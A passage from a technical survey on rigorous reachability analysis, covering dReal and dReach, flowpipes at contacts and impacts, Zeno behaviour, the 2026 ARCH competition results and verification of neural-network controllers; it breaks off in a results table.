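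Time-domain pruning cuts the duration into short slices and discards any slice where the enclosure misses the target. Even a solution that starts at 1 stays above 0.5 until t = 0.693, so with slices of 0.1 the program can discard every slice before t = 0.6.

Backward pruning runs the equation in reverse, as x' = x, from the final values. Those values came from starting values of at most 0.5e, about 1.359, so the starting range shrinks from [1, 4] to [1, 1.359]. The program repeats the three operations until nothing changes, then splits boxes.

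Before calling CAPD, the program can rule out some values with little computation by multiplying the range of the slopes by the range of times, as in the test for a coarse box.

The loops in Gao and colleagues' pseudocode for these operations mistakenly stop before processing the last time slice, so a program that followed the pseudocode literally could discard a true solution. The proof relies on the formal definitions, which cover the whole interval. dReal's code does not necessarily have the same error.

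### At all times up to t

For a simple safety question, dReal can treat time as an ordinary real variable. To check that x stays below 1.05 up to time 10, we ask whether x ≥ 1.05 at some t between 0 and 10. An answer of "unsatisfiable" means that x stays below 1.05 throughout the interval, including between grid times.

Some questions also restrict the path that leads to the final state. Suppose the oscillator starts at x = 1, v = 0. Can it be at x ≥ 0.95 at some time t between 1 and 10, if x has stayed above −0.5 at all times up to t? The formula has the form "there is a t such that, for every t' from 0 to t, x(t') > −0.5", together with the other conditions. The answer is no, because x falls to −0.5 at about t = 2.09 and does not exceed 0.55 between t = 1 and then. Without the restriction the answer would be yes, because x returns to 1 at t = 2π.

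Gao and colleagues allow "for all" only over time in such formulas, which lets the program check the condition as it follows the trajectory. Once a whole slice of the enclosure lies below −0.5, the program can discard every later value of t. The restriction makes pruning more effective, although it complicates the formula. In dReal's input language the keyword is forall_t, which mainly states conditions that must hold throughout a mode, such as a ball staying above the floor between bounces.

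### Can the oscillator reach 1.05?

Let the oscillator start at x₀ = 1, v₀ = 0, and let t range from 0 to 10. The question is whether x can reach 1.05. The formula is

x₀ = 1,  v₀ = 0,  x = x₀ cos t + v₀ sin t,  v = −x₀ sin t + v₀ cos t,  x ≥ 1.05.

dReal would receive the differential equation rather than its solution, but the meaning is the same. The true x never exceeds 1, so the formula has no solution.

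The δ-weakening loosens every line. With δ = 0.01, the starting values may each be off by 0.01, so the oscillator's circle can have a radius of up to 1.01005. The final x may differ from the value on that circle by another 0.01, so x can be at most 1.02005. The goal drops to 1.04, which is still above that maximum, so a δ-complete solver must answer "unsatisfiable".

With δ = 0.1 the goal's threshold drops from 1.05 to 0.95, and the oscillator meets it at the start. The weakened formula now has a solution but the original still has none, so δ-completeness allows either answer. In practice dReal would probably still return "unsatisfiable", because forward pruning from a single starting point gives a narrow enclosure that stays below 1.05.

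The changeover comes at δ ≈ 0.0166, about a third of the safety margin of 0.05, because three slacks add up, one each in the start, the motion and the goal. If the user fixes the start through the ranges of the variables, which the weakening does not change, the changeover rises to 0.025.

For a general system, let K be the largest factor by which the motion can magnify an error of size δ in the starting values. The solver must answer "unsatisfiable" whenever

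(K + 2)·δ < safety margin.

For an unstable system, K grows exponentially with time. The distance between nearby Lorenz solutions grows by a factor of roughly e⁹, or 8,000, over ten time units, so a margin of 0.05 would need a δ of about 6 × 10⁻⁶. Every mode change also adds slack. *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (Gao, Kong and colleagues, 2014) loosens the conditions for a bounce so that the ball's height may be off by δ when it hits the floor and its new speed may be off by another δ. The motion up to the next bounce can magnify these errors.

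Users rarely know the margin in advance, so they can start with a coarse δ and reduce it whenever the answer is "δ-satisfiable". An "unsatisfiable" answer at any stage settles the question, and a small enough δ must produce one if the system is safe with some positive margin. If the margin is zero, the solver may answer "δ-satisfiable" however small δ is. The oscillator, for example, never satisfies x > 1, but it satisfies x > 1 − δ for every positive δ.

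### How much "δ-satisfiable" tells the user

Gao and colleagues argue that engineers should treat a "δ-unsafe" system as unsafe, because every real system is subject to small disturbances and a design that fails under a tiny one is not safe in practice. This is sensible advice for checking a design, but the disturbance here is a change to the formula, as they point out, and it need not correspond to anything physical. The same δ applies to metres and to metres per second. Rewriting x ≥ 1.05 as 1000x ≥ 1050 leaves the meaning unchanged but loosens the bound on x by a thousand times less.

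The direction of the question matters more when an optimizer is involved. A checker that tests whether a plan can reach a forbidden state, and accepts the plan only on "unsatisfiable", never accepts a plan because of the tolerance. But if a planner searches for a plan that can reach the goal and treats "δ-satisfiable" as success, it may return one that works only because of the tolerance. A plan with many mode changes can use the tolerance again at each change. This is the same kind of error as a discretization exploit, but it comes from the tolerance rather than the time step.

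To prove that a goal is reachable, the user needs the opposite version of the problem, in which δ makes the conditions harder to meet. Gao recommends this version for choosing the parameters of a design. The solver then returns either "true", which is exact, or "δ-false", which means the hardened formula is false. No numbers satisfy a hardened equation, so the user has to write the motion directly into the goal, as in cos t ≤ −0.9.

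An "unsatisfiable" answer is also limited, because it proves only that no trajectory satisfies all the conditions together, including the ranges the user chose for the variables. If the ranges are too narrow, the solver ignores the trajectories that leave them. A flowpipe tool has to prove at every step that its coarse box contains the trajectories, whereas dReal assumes that they stay within the user's ranges.

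### dReach and the bouncing ball

dReach is a front end for hybrid systems. The user describes the modes and the jumps between them, and sets δ and a limit k on the number of mode changes. dReach then writes a formula with a separate copy of the equations for each stretch between changes. A "safe" answer covers only trajectories with a permitted number of changes and within the time limit for each mode. Kong, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *dReach*, stress that the solver searches for one bad trajectory and does not have to store the whole reachable set, which can become very large when a system has many modes.

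Their example file for a ball with air resistance shows how the assumed ranges can matter. The file sets v' = −g − 0.45v² while the ball falls. The velocity v is negative then, so the drag term has the wrong sign and speeds the ball up. Under these equations, a ball dropped from 5 metres would hit the floor at about 44 metres per second, compared with 9.9 without air. But the file limits the speed to 18 metres per second, which the ball would exceed after falling 3.1 metres. The ball therefore never reaches the floor within the permitted ranges, and every question that requires a bounce is unsatisfiable. A user who asked whether the ball could do something dangerous after its first bounce would get "safe" for the wrong reason. The user could find the mistake by first asking whether the ball can bounce at all.

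The dReach web page by dReal's developers has the signs right but mixes two models. Its listing uses a drag of 0.1v² and a bounce that keeps 95% of the speed, while the formula dReach supposedly generated from it uses a drag of 0.45v and a bounce that keeps 90%. According to the page, a ball starting at a height of about 8.73 can reach 0.45 after five bounces. The run used δ = 0.1, which lowers the goal to 0.35 and loosens every bounce, so its answer does not prove this claim. The claim is still true for the generated formula, whose exact solution peaks at about 0.453 after the fifth bounce.

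### The experiments of 2013

Gao and colleagues first published their experiments in 2013, using a desktop computer with a 3.4 GHz processor. The table gives a selection.

| Model | Mode changes | Equations | δ | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 3 | 20 | 0.001 | δ-satisfiable | 43 s |
| Atrial fibrillation | 23 | 120 | 0.001 | δ-satisfiable | 4,528 s |
| Atrial fibrillation | 55 | 280 | 0.001 | δ-satisfiable | 19,990 s |
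| Prostate cancer treatment | 2 | 15 | 0.002 | δ-satisfiable | 363 s |
| Electronic oscillator | 11 | 72 | 0.01 | unsatisfiable | 7.8 s |
| Bouncing ball with drag | 20 | 42 | 0.001 | δ-satisfiable | 2.2 s |
| Bouncing ball with drag | 40 | 82 | 0.001 | unsatisfiable | 0.26 s |

The largest formula, for a heart-rhythm disorder, has 280 equations and 616 variables and took about five and a half hours. It covers 56 stretches of motion, separated by 55 mode changes, and each stretch has its own copy of a five-equation system. Each copy has 11 variables (five starting values, five final values and a duration), for a total of 616. CAPD therefore only had to enclose solutions of a small system. The experiment is good evidence that dReal can handle long sequences of modes, but it does not test systems with many state variables.

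It is also not evidence about proofs of safety, because the answer was "δ-satisfiable", meaning that the solver found a trajectory of the loosened model. Gao and colleagues report that simulation can confirm this trajectory. All the "unsatisfiable" answers in their results were for the smaller models and took less than eight seconds. The experiments therefore do not show how dReal performs when a proof of safety requires a long search, which is the case that matters most for checking plans.

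### Which version still handles differential equations

The documented support for differential equations is in dReal3, which Zufferey described in 2016. dReal3 accepts the equations either directly, in a non-standard notation, or through dReach, and it uses CAPD and the interval library IBEX.

Its successor, dReal4, appears to have dropped support for differential equations. The installation instructions in dReal's code repository list IBEX and two optimization libraries as requirements, but not CAPD, and none of the command-line options concerns differential equations. This is an inference, because the developers do not state there that they removed the support. A third-party catalogue entry, gitmoss.fyi's *dReal* (2025), marks the solver as not maintained. That is weak evidence, but it agrees with the old version number, 4.21.06.2, which the repository still gave in May 2026.

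dReach has no clear direct successor. The closest replacement for the missing part is DynIbex, which builds on IBEX, the library that dReal4 already uses. DynIbex supplies the enclosures, but a user would have to build the logical search around them. Version 2.3 of DynIbex dates from February 2025. Research on combining logical solvers with differential equations has continued elsewhere, for example in a Prague doctoral thesis by Kolárik (2024).

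dReal4 can still prove some facts about trajectories without integrating anything. For x' = −x, the quantity x² changes at the rate −2x². A solution that starts inside [−1, 1] could leave only if this rate were zero or positive at a point where x² = 1. The formula "x² = 1 and −2x² ≥ 0" contains no differential equation, and a δ-complete solver must call it unsatisfiable for any δ below 2/3. That proves that the solution stays in the interval for all time. The user has to find a suitable quantity first, and for most nonlinear systems this is the hard part.

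## What happens to an enclosure at contacts, impacts and mode switches?

A simulator that tests for collisions only at grid times can miss a thin wall, and a planner can exploit this. A body at 100 metres per second moves 1 metre in a step of 0.01 seconds, so only about one launch point in ten puts a sample inside a wall 0.1 metres thick. A planner that can shift the launch point will easily find one where the simulator misses the collision. A flowpipe prevents this because it covers the whole step, so it must overlap the wall and the verdict cannot be "safe".

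A plan that must avoid all contact needs nothing more, but when a robot walks or grasps, contact is part of the plan and the program has to compute what happens afterwards. The existence test for a single step assumes a Lipschitz right-hand side, which contact violates. An impact changes the velocity instantly, which no finite rate of change can do. Dry friction on a sliding block has a roughly constant size and always opposes the motion, so the acceleration might jump from −5 to +5 metres per second squared as the velocity passes from positive to negative. If the equation also assigns −5 at zero velocity, a block at rest has no solution, because its velocity would have to fall, but friction pushes any negative velocity back up towards zero.

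### Modes, guards and resets

Hybrid models avoid the problem by confining each smooth equation to its own mode. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) describes each mode by its flow, which is the differential equation, and its invariant, which is the region where that equation applies. A transition between modes has a guard, which is the set of states in which it may happen, and a reset, which gives the state afterwards.

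For a bouncing ball with height x and velocity v, the flow is x' = v, v' = −9.81, and the invariant is x ≥ 0. The guard is x = 0 with v < 0. If the ball keeps 80% of its speed at each bounce, the reset replaces v with −0.8v. Between bounces the equation is smooth, so the earlier proofs apply.

In Tang and Althoff's definition, a state inside a guard may jump at once or stay in its mode until it leaves the invariant. For the ball, the jump must happen at once, because a moment later the ball would be below the floor. But if the guard is a wide region, a sound method has to cover every time at which the jump could happen.

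### Cutting a flowpipe at a guard

*Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024) describes the common procedure, which the ball illustrates. In this example, the ball starts between 4.9 and 5.1 metres up, moving downwards at no more than 0.2 metres per second. Iraky and Sogokon use the same starting ranges for a bouncing ball that TERA encloses over 5 time units.

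The program first ignores the floor and computes the flowpipe for free fall until the whole set has passed through the floor. With steps of 0.01 seconds, this happens at 1.02 seconds. Five pieces of the flowpipe, covering 0.97 to 1.02 seconds, touch the floor.

Next, the program cuts each of these pieces with the plane x = 0 and keeps the slice. If the pieces are upright boxes, the slices contain impact velocities from −10.21 to −9.52 metres per second. The true velocities lie between −10.01 and −9.80, so the computed range is more than three times as wide as the true one. An upright box includes every combination of the heights and velocities in its ranges, so its slice at floor level includes velocities that no ball has when it lands. The reset then turns the computed impact velocities into upward velocities from 7.61 to 8.17 metres per second.

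Each of the five slices becomes a starting set for the next flight. If each set again touched five pieces, there would be nearly ten million sets after ten bounces. *Hybrid zonotopes* (2021) describes this worst-case exponential growth. The usual remedy is to enclose groups of slices in fewer convex sets. Merging all five slices into one box keeps the computation small, but the box no longer shows which ball landed when. At 8 metres per second, an uncertainty of 0.05 seconds in the landing time becomes an uncertainty of 0.4 metres in height.

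The shape of the set also affects the loss. A slice through a zonotope need not be a zonotope. For example, a plane can cut a cube in a triangle, which has no centre of symmetry, so a tool that works with zonotopes has to enclose the triangle in a larger shape. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019) lists three strategies for curved sets: enclose the set in a simpler zonotope and intersect that with the guard, map the set onto the guard without computing an intersection, or enclose the intersection directly when the guard itself is curved. The best choice depends on the system. For curved guards, Kochdumper and Althoff give a polynomial-time method in *Reachability Analysis for Hybrid Systems with Nonlinear Guard Sets*.

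Hybrid zonotopes avoid merging by adding factors that can only be −1 or 1, so one object can hold many separate pieces. The 2021 paper uses them to represent reachable sets exactly, but for discrete-time systems. Such a set can be exact at every grid time and still miss the thin wall between those times. *Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes* (Xie, Zhang and Alanwar, 2025) adds polynomial terms so the pieces can also be curved.

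A guard can make an enclosure smaller, because intersecting the enclosure with the guard removes the spread along the direction of motion. In the 2026 ARCH competition, the CORA team placed two artificial guards across the flow of a pair of coupled oscillators, which have no mode changes. Geretti and colleagues report that the enclosure would have grown out of control without these guards.

### Grazing contact

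The procedure works best when every trajectory crosses the guard at a clear angle. Suppose instead that a ball thrown straight up would peak somewhere between 1 centimetre below a ceiling and 1 centimetre above it. Some trajectories hit the ceiling and others turn back just short of it.

A ball thrown with enough speed to rise a height ε above the ceiling hits the ceiling at speed √(2gε), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For ε = 0.1 millimetres, the impact speed is 4.4 centimetres per second. The slope of this square root is infinite at ε = 0, so there is no finite bound on the derivative for the mean-value form to use, and no polynomial in the starting state approximates the speed closely near that point.

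A sound program has to follow both outcomes. It applies the reset to the part of the flowpipe that touches the ceiling and continues the part below the ceiling without the reset. For an ordinary bounce, the two branches stay close together because a very gentle hit barely changes the motion. If the touch trips a switch that shuts down a motor, the branches separate permanently, and the safety proof must cover both.

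Ordinary simulators also have trouble with contacts. Many detect them by checking whether the distance to a surface changes sign between two grid times. If a ball passes through a sensor line instead of hitting a solid ceiling, and rises less than 0.12 millimetres above the line, it can cross the line twice within a single 0.01-second step. The distance then has the same sign at both ends of the step, so the check misses both crossings.

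### Infinitely many bounces

A ball dropped from 5 metres that keeps 80% of its speed at each bounce first lands after 1.01 seconds. Each flight between bounces lasts 80% as long as the one before, so the flight times form a geometric series with a finite sum, and the ball bounces infinitely many times before 9.09 seconds. After the 35th bounce, each flight lasts less than a millisecond. A tool that processes one bounce at a time never reaches 9.09 seconds, and a proof limited to a fixed number of bounces does not cover the motion after them.

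This is called Zeno behaviour. *Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems* (2017) calls the limiting state the Zeno point and the moment the system reaches it the Zeno time. The ball's Zeno point is rest on the floor. The ball can't reach it in a finite number of bounces, so the usual definition of a reachable state excludes it. The paper defines larger "safe" reachable sets that include all Zeno points.

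*Dynamics and Optimal Control of State-Triggered Affine Hybrid Systems* (2024) gives an example in which the Zeno time has a formula. A point moves right at speed a and down at speed b. When its height y reaches 0, the reset sets y to c times its horizontal position x and then sets x to 0. If ca < b, the jumps accumulate at time

y₀/b + c/(b − ca)·(x₀ + a·y₀/b).

With a = 1, b = 2, c = 1 and a start at x₀ = 0, y₀ = 2, the jumps come at times 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, and accumulate at 2. A program could use the formula for this accumulation time to enclose it for a whole box of starting points without following any jumps. Most contact problems have no such formula, but a conserved or shrinking quantity can help. The bouncing ball's energy never increases, so the ball never rises above its starting height. The user still has to add a mode in which the ball lies on the floor to describe the motion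 after the Zeno time.

### Several contacts at once

In a plane, a contact with friction can be open, sticking, sliding left or sliding right. Two feet that each touch the ground at heel and toe have four contacts and up to 4⁴ = 256 modes. Eight contacts have up to 65,536. Geometry rules out some combinations, but if the enclosure doesn't determine the order in which the contacts land, the integrator may have to follow many of the rest.

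The outcome can also depend on the order in which a program resolves the impacts. Suppose a ball moving at speed 1 hits the first of two identical balls that are at rest and touching. If the program resolves the contacts one at a time as elastic collisions, the last ball leaves at speed 1 and the others stop. If it resolves both contacts at once, with the usual rule that each pair separates as fast as it approached, the first ball bounces back at speed 1/3 and the other two move forward together at speed 2/3. Both outcomes conserve momentum and energy. *Contact aware Control of Dynamic Manipulation*, a research poster, notes that even a block sliding into a wall can have more than one outcome.

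Some problems with rigid bodies have no ordinary solution. Paul Painlevé described such a case in 1895. Let a uniform rod of mass m slide along the floor with its lower end in front, at an angle θ to the floor and without rotating. If N is the upward force from the floor and μ is the friction coefficient, the lower end accelerates upwards at

−g + (N/m)·(1 + 3 cos θ (cos θ − μ sin θ)).

For tan θ = 2 and μ = 1.5, the last bracket equals −0.2. A larger contact force N then accelerates the end downward more, because friction turns the rod into the floor. If the end would fall through the floor without a contact force, no value of N can prevent it. If the rod rotates fast enough that the end would lift off without a contact force, there are two solutions. The end can leave the floor, with N = 0, or a positive N can hold it there.

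If there are several solutions, an enclosure has to contain all of them. If there are none, a program may find no later states and report "safe", although the model has only stopped describing the motion. An optimizer that searches for safe plans could find states where this happens. The user has to check that every trajectory continues to the end of the time interval, or choose a contact law that guarantees it.

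### Springs and differential inclusions

The rigid wall can instead be modelled as a stiff spring that pushes back in proportion to how deep the body sinks in. With a stiffness of k = 10⁵ newtons per metre and a mass of 1 kilogram, the natural frequency is √(k/m), or about 316 radians per second. Each contact lasts half a period, about 10 milliseconds. The spring's force is Lipschitz, but the basic box test passes only for steps up to 1/316 of a second, or 3.2 milliseconds. Higher-order steps must also stop at first touch, because the force has a kink there.

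An ordinary simulator can make large errors even with shorter steps. With a step of 1 millisecond, explicit Euler multiplies the energy by 1.1 at each step, or by about 2.6 over the ten or so steps of a contact. In a plan with many bounces, the simulated system would gain energy at every bounce. A rigorous enclosure excludes this gain if it is tight enough.

The spring also changes the problem, because a 1-kilogram body at 100 metres per second would sink 0.32 metres into it, more than the thickness of the wall. If the force ends at the back of the wall, the body emerges at about 95 metres per second, and a flowpipe would correctly show this. Stopping the body within 0.1 metres takes a stiffness of at least 10⁶, which reduces the longest step to 1 millisecond. The sampling simulator would need the same step to be sure of detecting the wall. In general, stopping a body of speed v within a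 depth d limits the step to d/v. A flowpipe program needs such short steps only during contact.

Engineers often add a damper to the spring, as Tang and Althoff do in their robot model. The damping force then jumps from zero at first touch, so the model again needs a guard. An enclosure does not show whether any of these laws matches a real collision.

A differential inclusion, x' ∈ F(x), keeps the jump in the force but allows a range of values there. The rate of change may be any member of the set F(x). For dry friction, F(x) contains a single value while the block slides. At zero velocity, it contains every value between the two sliding forces, including the zero that lets the block rest. Solutions exist under standard conditions, for example when the sets F(x) are bounded and convex, with no gaps at the jumps.

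The simplest way to enclose motion with friction is to treat friction as an unknown disturbance within its bounds, but this discards the fact that friction opposes motion. For a block at rest with a friction coefficient of 0.5, the enclosure allows speeds up to 4.9 metres per second and displacements up to 2.45 metres after one second. To prove that the block actually stays at rest, the program needs a separate mode for sticking, which reintroduces guards and mode counts.

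*Contact aware Control of Dynamic Manipulation* models the collision itself with a differential inclusion, so that contacts may act in any order. Its simulation solves for contact forces that are never negative and are zero when the bodies separate. This problem always has a solution, so the simulation always has an outcome, but it returns only one of the possible outcomes at a time.

### The hybrid benchmarks of 2026

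Two problems in the 2026 competition test how tools handle guards. One models predator and prey populations with x' = 3x − 3xy and y' = xy − y. The guard is a circle of radius 0.161 around the equilibrium at (1, 1). The system starts at y = 1 with x within 0.012 of 1.3, and runs for 3.64 time units, about one cycle. All trajectories pass through the bottom of the circle, but near the top some cut through and others miss. Each tool had to show that some trajectories cross the circle twice, others cross it four times, and none crosses it an odd number of times. The smallest box around all the final states also had to have an area below 0.01.

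The other problem models a spacecraft approaching a station, with two position and two velocity variables. The spacecraft starts in a square with 50-metre sides, several hundred metres away, and its controller changes when it comes within 100 metres along one axis. The mission may abort at any moment between 120 and 150 minutes, after which the spacecraft drifts without control. The tools had to prove that it stays within a viewing cone and a speed limit on final approach, and that it misses the station after an abort. The competition had raised the speed limit from 0.05 to 0.055 metres per second because a counterexample showed that the system could not meet the original limit.

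| Tool | Predator and prey, time | Predator and prey, final area | Spacecraft, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariadne | 81 s | 0.00025 | not finished |
| CORA | 9.6 s | 0.0089 | 37 s |
| DynIbex | 21 s | 0.00065 | 141 s |
| JuliaReach | 1.6 s | 0.00009 | 61 s |

CORA's final area was just within the limit and about 100 times as large as JuliaReach's. JuliaReach split the starting range into five, which helps explain the difference. The theorem prover KeYmaera X proved that the populations stay on a closed orbit, but it did not check the crossings. PRoTECT, which searches for functions that separate safe states from unsafe ones, could not handle either problem.

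The spacecraft results show why merging matters. Even with CORA's longest time step, 0.2 minutes, the abort window spans 150 pieces of the flowpipe, and an abort can begin in any of them. CORA and JuliaReach merged the pieces, but Ariadne had no way to recombine trajectories and generated too many. Geretti and colleagues report computation times but no widths for this problem, so we can't tell how much accuracy was lost by merging.

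Neither problem includes an impact. In the predator-prey system, the equations are the same inside and outside the circle, so an inaccurate crossing does not change the later motion. For the spacecraft, only the controller changes at a switch, with no jump in position or velocity. A third problem, a power network with a fault, changes mode at known times, so it needs no guard intersection. Only CORA completed it, taking 299 seconds.

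### Robots that make contact

Published results for robots with contact involve few variables. In *Formal Verification of Robotic Contact Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, Tang and Althoff present a new method for guard intersections that includes time delays, and use it to verify that a robot is safe when it traps part of a person against a surface. Their 2024 paper models a robot arm pressing on a surface with five state variables, two modes and one contact. They fitted the model to two real three-joint robots, which touched a rigid plane at 0.1 to 0.25 metres per second.

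*Differentiable Invariant Sets for Hybrid Limit Cycles with Application to Legged Robots* (Madabushi, Harapanahalli and colleagues, 2026) studies a two-legged robot walking in a plane. The robot has four state variables (the length and angle of the standing leg and their rates of change) and one impact per step. The program surrounds the intended motion with an ellipsoid, moves the ellipsoid forward through the step, cuts it where the swinging foot lands and applies the reset. The cut is exact because the intersection of a plane and an ellipsoid is itself an ellipsoid. If every state after the impact lies inside the starting ellipsoid, the robot stays within the computed tube for any number of steps.

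The theorem requires every trajectory to meet the guard at a nonzero speed, which excludes grazing, and Madabushi and colleagues also assume that Zeno behaviour does not occur. Their computation took 19.56 seconds. They compare this with 17.7 minutes for a sum-of-squares method and about 36 hours for a method that solves a partial differential equation, both on a different walker with four variables, but caution that the methods are not directly comparable.

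The sum-of-squares approach uses no time steps. It proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, and uses such polynomials to bound where the system can go. Tedrake and colleagues extended it to rigid bodies with friction and inelastic impacts. According to Madabushi and colleagues, the method usually handles fewer than ten state variables.

The walking result is not yet a rigorous enclosure. The theorem assumes exact solutions of the equations that move the ellipsoid, but the program solves them with Euler steps, does not bound the error, and checks the ellipsoids only at grid times. These gaps matter more because Madabushi and colleagues then use gradient descent to choose a controller that improves the computed bound, which made the tube 4.25 times as large. The search could favour controllers for which the Euler error makes the bound look better than it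 is. Simulations stayed inside the tube, including 100 runs of 15 steps each for the original controller, so there is no sign that this happened.

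## Can the behaviour of a neural-network controller be enclosed?

Madabushi and colleagues used gradient descent to tune their walking robot's controller, and engineers train neural-network controllers in much the same way. A neural network alternates between forming weighted sums of its inputs and applying a simple function, called the activation, to each sum. Common activations are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, and the S-shaped functions tanh and sigmoid. A trained network is therefore an explicit formula, and a program can enclose its output over a whole set of inputs.

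The machine under control, called the plant, moves continuously, but the network usually acts only at sampling times spaced δ apart. At each one, it reads the state x and computes a control u = N(x). The actuators hold u constant until the next sampling time, while the plant follows x' = f(x, u).

For each period, a verification program encloses the network's output over the current set of states, then encloses the plant's flow over that period, treating u as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero. The flow step can use any of the earlier methods. The kink in a ReLU does not interfere with this step, because the network is not evaluated during the flow.

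### How a stable loop comes to look unstable

Take the plant x' = x + u with a period of 0.1, and a network with two ReLU neurons that computes u = −2·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x), which equals −2x. With u constant, the plant ends the period at

x(0.1) = e^0.1·x + (e^0.1 − 1)·u ≈ 1.105x + 0.105u.

Substituting u = −2x gives 0.895x, so every state shrinks by about 10% per period.

Now suppose the program stores only ranges. If x lies in [−r, r], then u lies in [−2r, 2r]. Both ranges are exact, but storing them separately allows the pair x = r, u = 2r, even though the network outputs −2r when x = r. The new half-width is therefore 1.105r + 0.105·2r, or 1.316r. After 50 periods the computed interval is about 900,000 times as wide as at the start, while the true set of states has shrunk to 0.4% of its original width. Sampling more often doesn't help, because as the period tends to zero, the computed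 interval grows like e^(3t) while the true states shrink like e^(−t).

This is the dependency problem again, since the state x appears both on its own and inside N(x). To avoid it, a program has to enclose the relation between state and control, not just the control's range.

### Polynomials through the network

A Taylor model can express the control as a polynomial in the state plus a small remainder. Suppose the network computes u = −2 tanh x and x lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. On this interval, tanh x is within 0.0038 of x − x³/3, so x(0.1) is within 0.0008 of 0.895x + 0.070x³. This encloses x(0.1) in ±0.4570. The exact range is ±0.4554, and treating x and u as separate intervals would give ±0.650.

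Verisig, an early tool for such loops, uses the fact that the sigmoid σ satisfies the differential equation σ' = σ(1 − σ). *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes how Verisig maps a sigmoid network to a hybrid system, which a flowpipe tool can then enclose. Verisig 2.0 adds preconditioning of the Taylor models. The POLAR tools, including *POLAR-Express* (2023), instead apply polynomial arithmetic to the network layer by layer.

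CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, whose shared factors preserve the link between state and control. It replaces the activations in each layer with polynomials and adds a bound on the error. CORA can also refine these approximations automatically, according to the neural-network volume of the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026). JuliaReach combines Taylor models for the plant with ordinary zonotopes for the network.

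The controller can even be an optimizer. In *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026) study controllers that choose the next controls by running a few rounds of gradient descent at each sampling time. They treat each round as a step of a second, digital system and carry Taylor models through it. The controllers predict the plant's motion with Euler steps of 0.1 or 0.2 seconds, but the proof uses a continuous-time plant, so it need not share the controller's time-stepping errors. They report verifying that a planar quadcopter and a cart balancing a pole converge to a box around the origin for a range of starting states. However, the formulas grow quickly. For the cart, the numerator of the gradient with respect to a single control has 31,158 terms.

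### Straight lines through the network

Polynomials become expensive in large networks. Linear bound propagation uses only straight lines: it encloses each activation between two lines and combines them into bounds of the form

a·x + b ≤ N(x) ≤ c·x + d.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) give a tutorial on the method in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. CROWN, the best-known version, works backwards from the output, so its bounds take account of how later layers use each neuron. Shen and Chou (2026) point out in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* that this often makes the bounds much tighter than those computed layer by layer from the input.

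The choice of lines matters, as the two-neuron network shows. On [−r, r], ReLU(x) lies below (x + r)/2 and above αx for any slope α between 0 and 1. These lines give

u ≤ r − (2α + 1)x.

Substituting this into the flow bounds x(0.1) by (1.105 − 0.21α)r. With α = 0, the bound on u never exceeds its true maximum of 2r, but the bound on x grows by about 10% per period. With α = 1/2, the bound on x stays constant. With α = 1, the bound on u rises as high as 4r, but the bound on x shrinks at the loop's true rate. So the lines that best bound the network alone can be the worst ones for the loop. α-CROWN adjusts such slopes by optimization, and its benefit depends on which quantity it optimizes.

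Splitting the box at x = 0 also removes the error, because a ReLU is linear on each side of its kink. The verifier α,β-CROWN splits undecided boxes automatically and can process tens of thousands of them at once on a graphics processor (GPU). CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, combines these linear bounds with the Taylor models of Flow*. It keeps the bounds in symbolic form, which preserves the dependence on the state in the flow step.

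### Bounds that obey their own equation

immrax, a tool from Georgia Tech, moves the ends of a box by a differential equation of their own. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) gives the construction. A solution can leave the box through its lower face in coordinate i only from a point on that face. The lower end therefore has to move only as fast as the smallest value of fᵢ on the face, rather than in the whole box. For n state variables, one trajectory of 2n numbers bounds all the solutions.

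In the one-dimensional loop each face is a single point, which restores the dependence between state and control. At x = r the rate is r − 2r = −r, so the box shrinks like e^(−t), as the true states do. In higher dimensions a face still contains a range of values for the other variables, and immrax uses CROWN to bound the network on that face.

This construction assumes that the network acts continuously, and immrax doesn't support sampling. The guarantee also applies to the exact trajectory of the box equation, so a program that approximates this trajectory with ordinary integration steps, without bounding their error, leaves the same gap as in the proof about the walking robot.

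### Proofs about a discrete-time map

Some verifiers analyse a discrete-time model instead of the continuous plant. The introductory examples of Li and colleagues use maps that give the next state directly, such as x + 0.1·N(x), where N is a learned network. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward analysis from the starting states with backward analysis from the goal and the unsafe states. In its model, the next state is x + δ·(F(x) + u(x) + ε), an explicit Euler step with a disturbance ε.

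Such a proof can be entirely correct about the map and still not hold for the continuous system, because the time step is now part of the world model. Suppose x' = x with x(0) = 1, and x must stay below 2.65 until t = 1. Ten Euler steps of 0.1 reach 2.594, so a sound verifier proves the map safe, but the true solution reaches 2.718. An optimizer that searches for plans in this map can exploit its time-stepping errors, as it could in a simulator, and the verifier will confirm the result. The proof also doesn't cover the times between steps.

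Xie and Alanwar use the classical fourth-order Runge-Kutta map, whose error in this example is only about 0.000002 at t = 1. They state that their certificates apply to the map. A proof about the continuous flow would also need a bound on the difference between map and flow over each step, which is of order h⁵, and an enclosure of the solution between steps. Validated Runge-Kutta programs such as DynIbex supply both.

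α,β-CROWN can handle continuous-time systems too, by using derivatives. For example, it can check that an energy-like function decreases along the flow at every state in a region. As in the dReal4 example, this involves no time step, but the user has to supply the function.

### The 2026 competition

Four tools took part in the neural-network category of the 2026 ARCH competition, which had 12 problems and ran all the tools on the same hardware. The largest plants had 12 state variables, and no network had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The table gives computation times in seconds for proofs about most of the continuous plants. A dash means the tool's results have no entry.

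| Problem (state variables) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (6) | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Cart with rotating weight, stay in box (4) | 9.0 | 2.9 | – | 66 |
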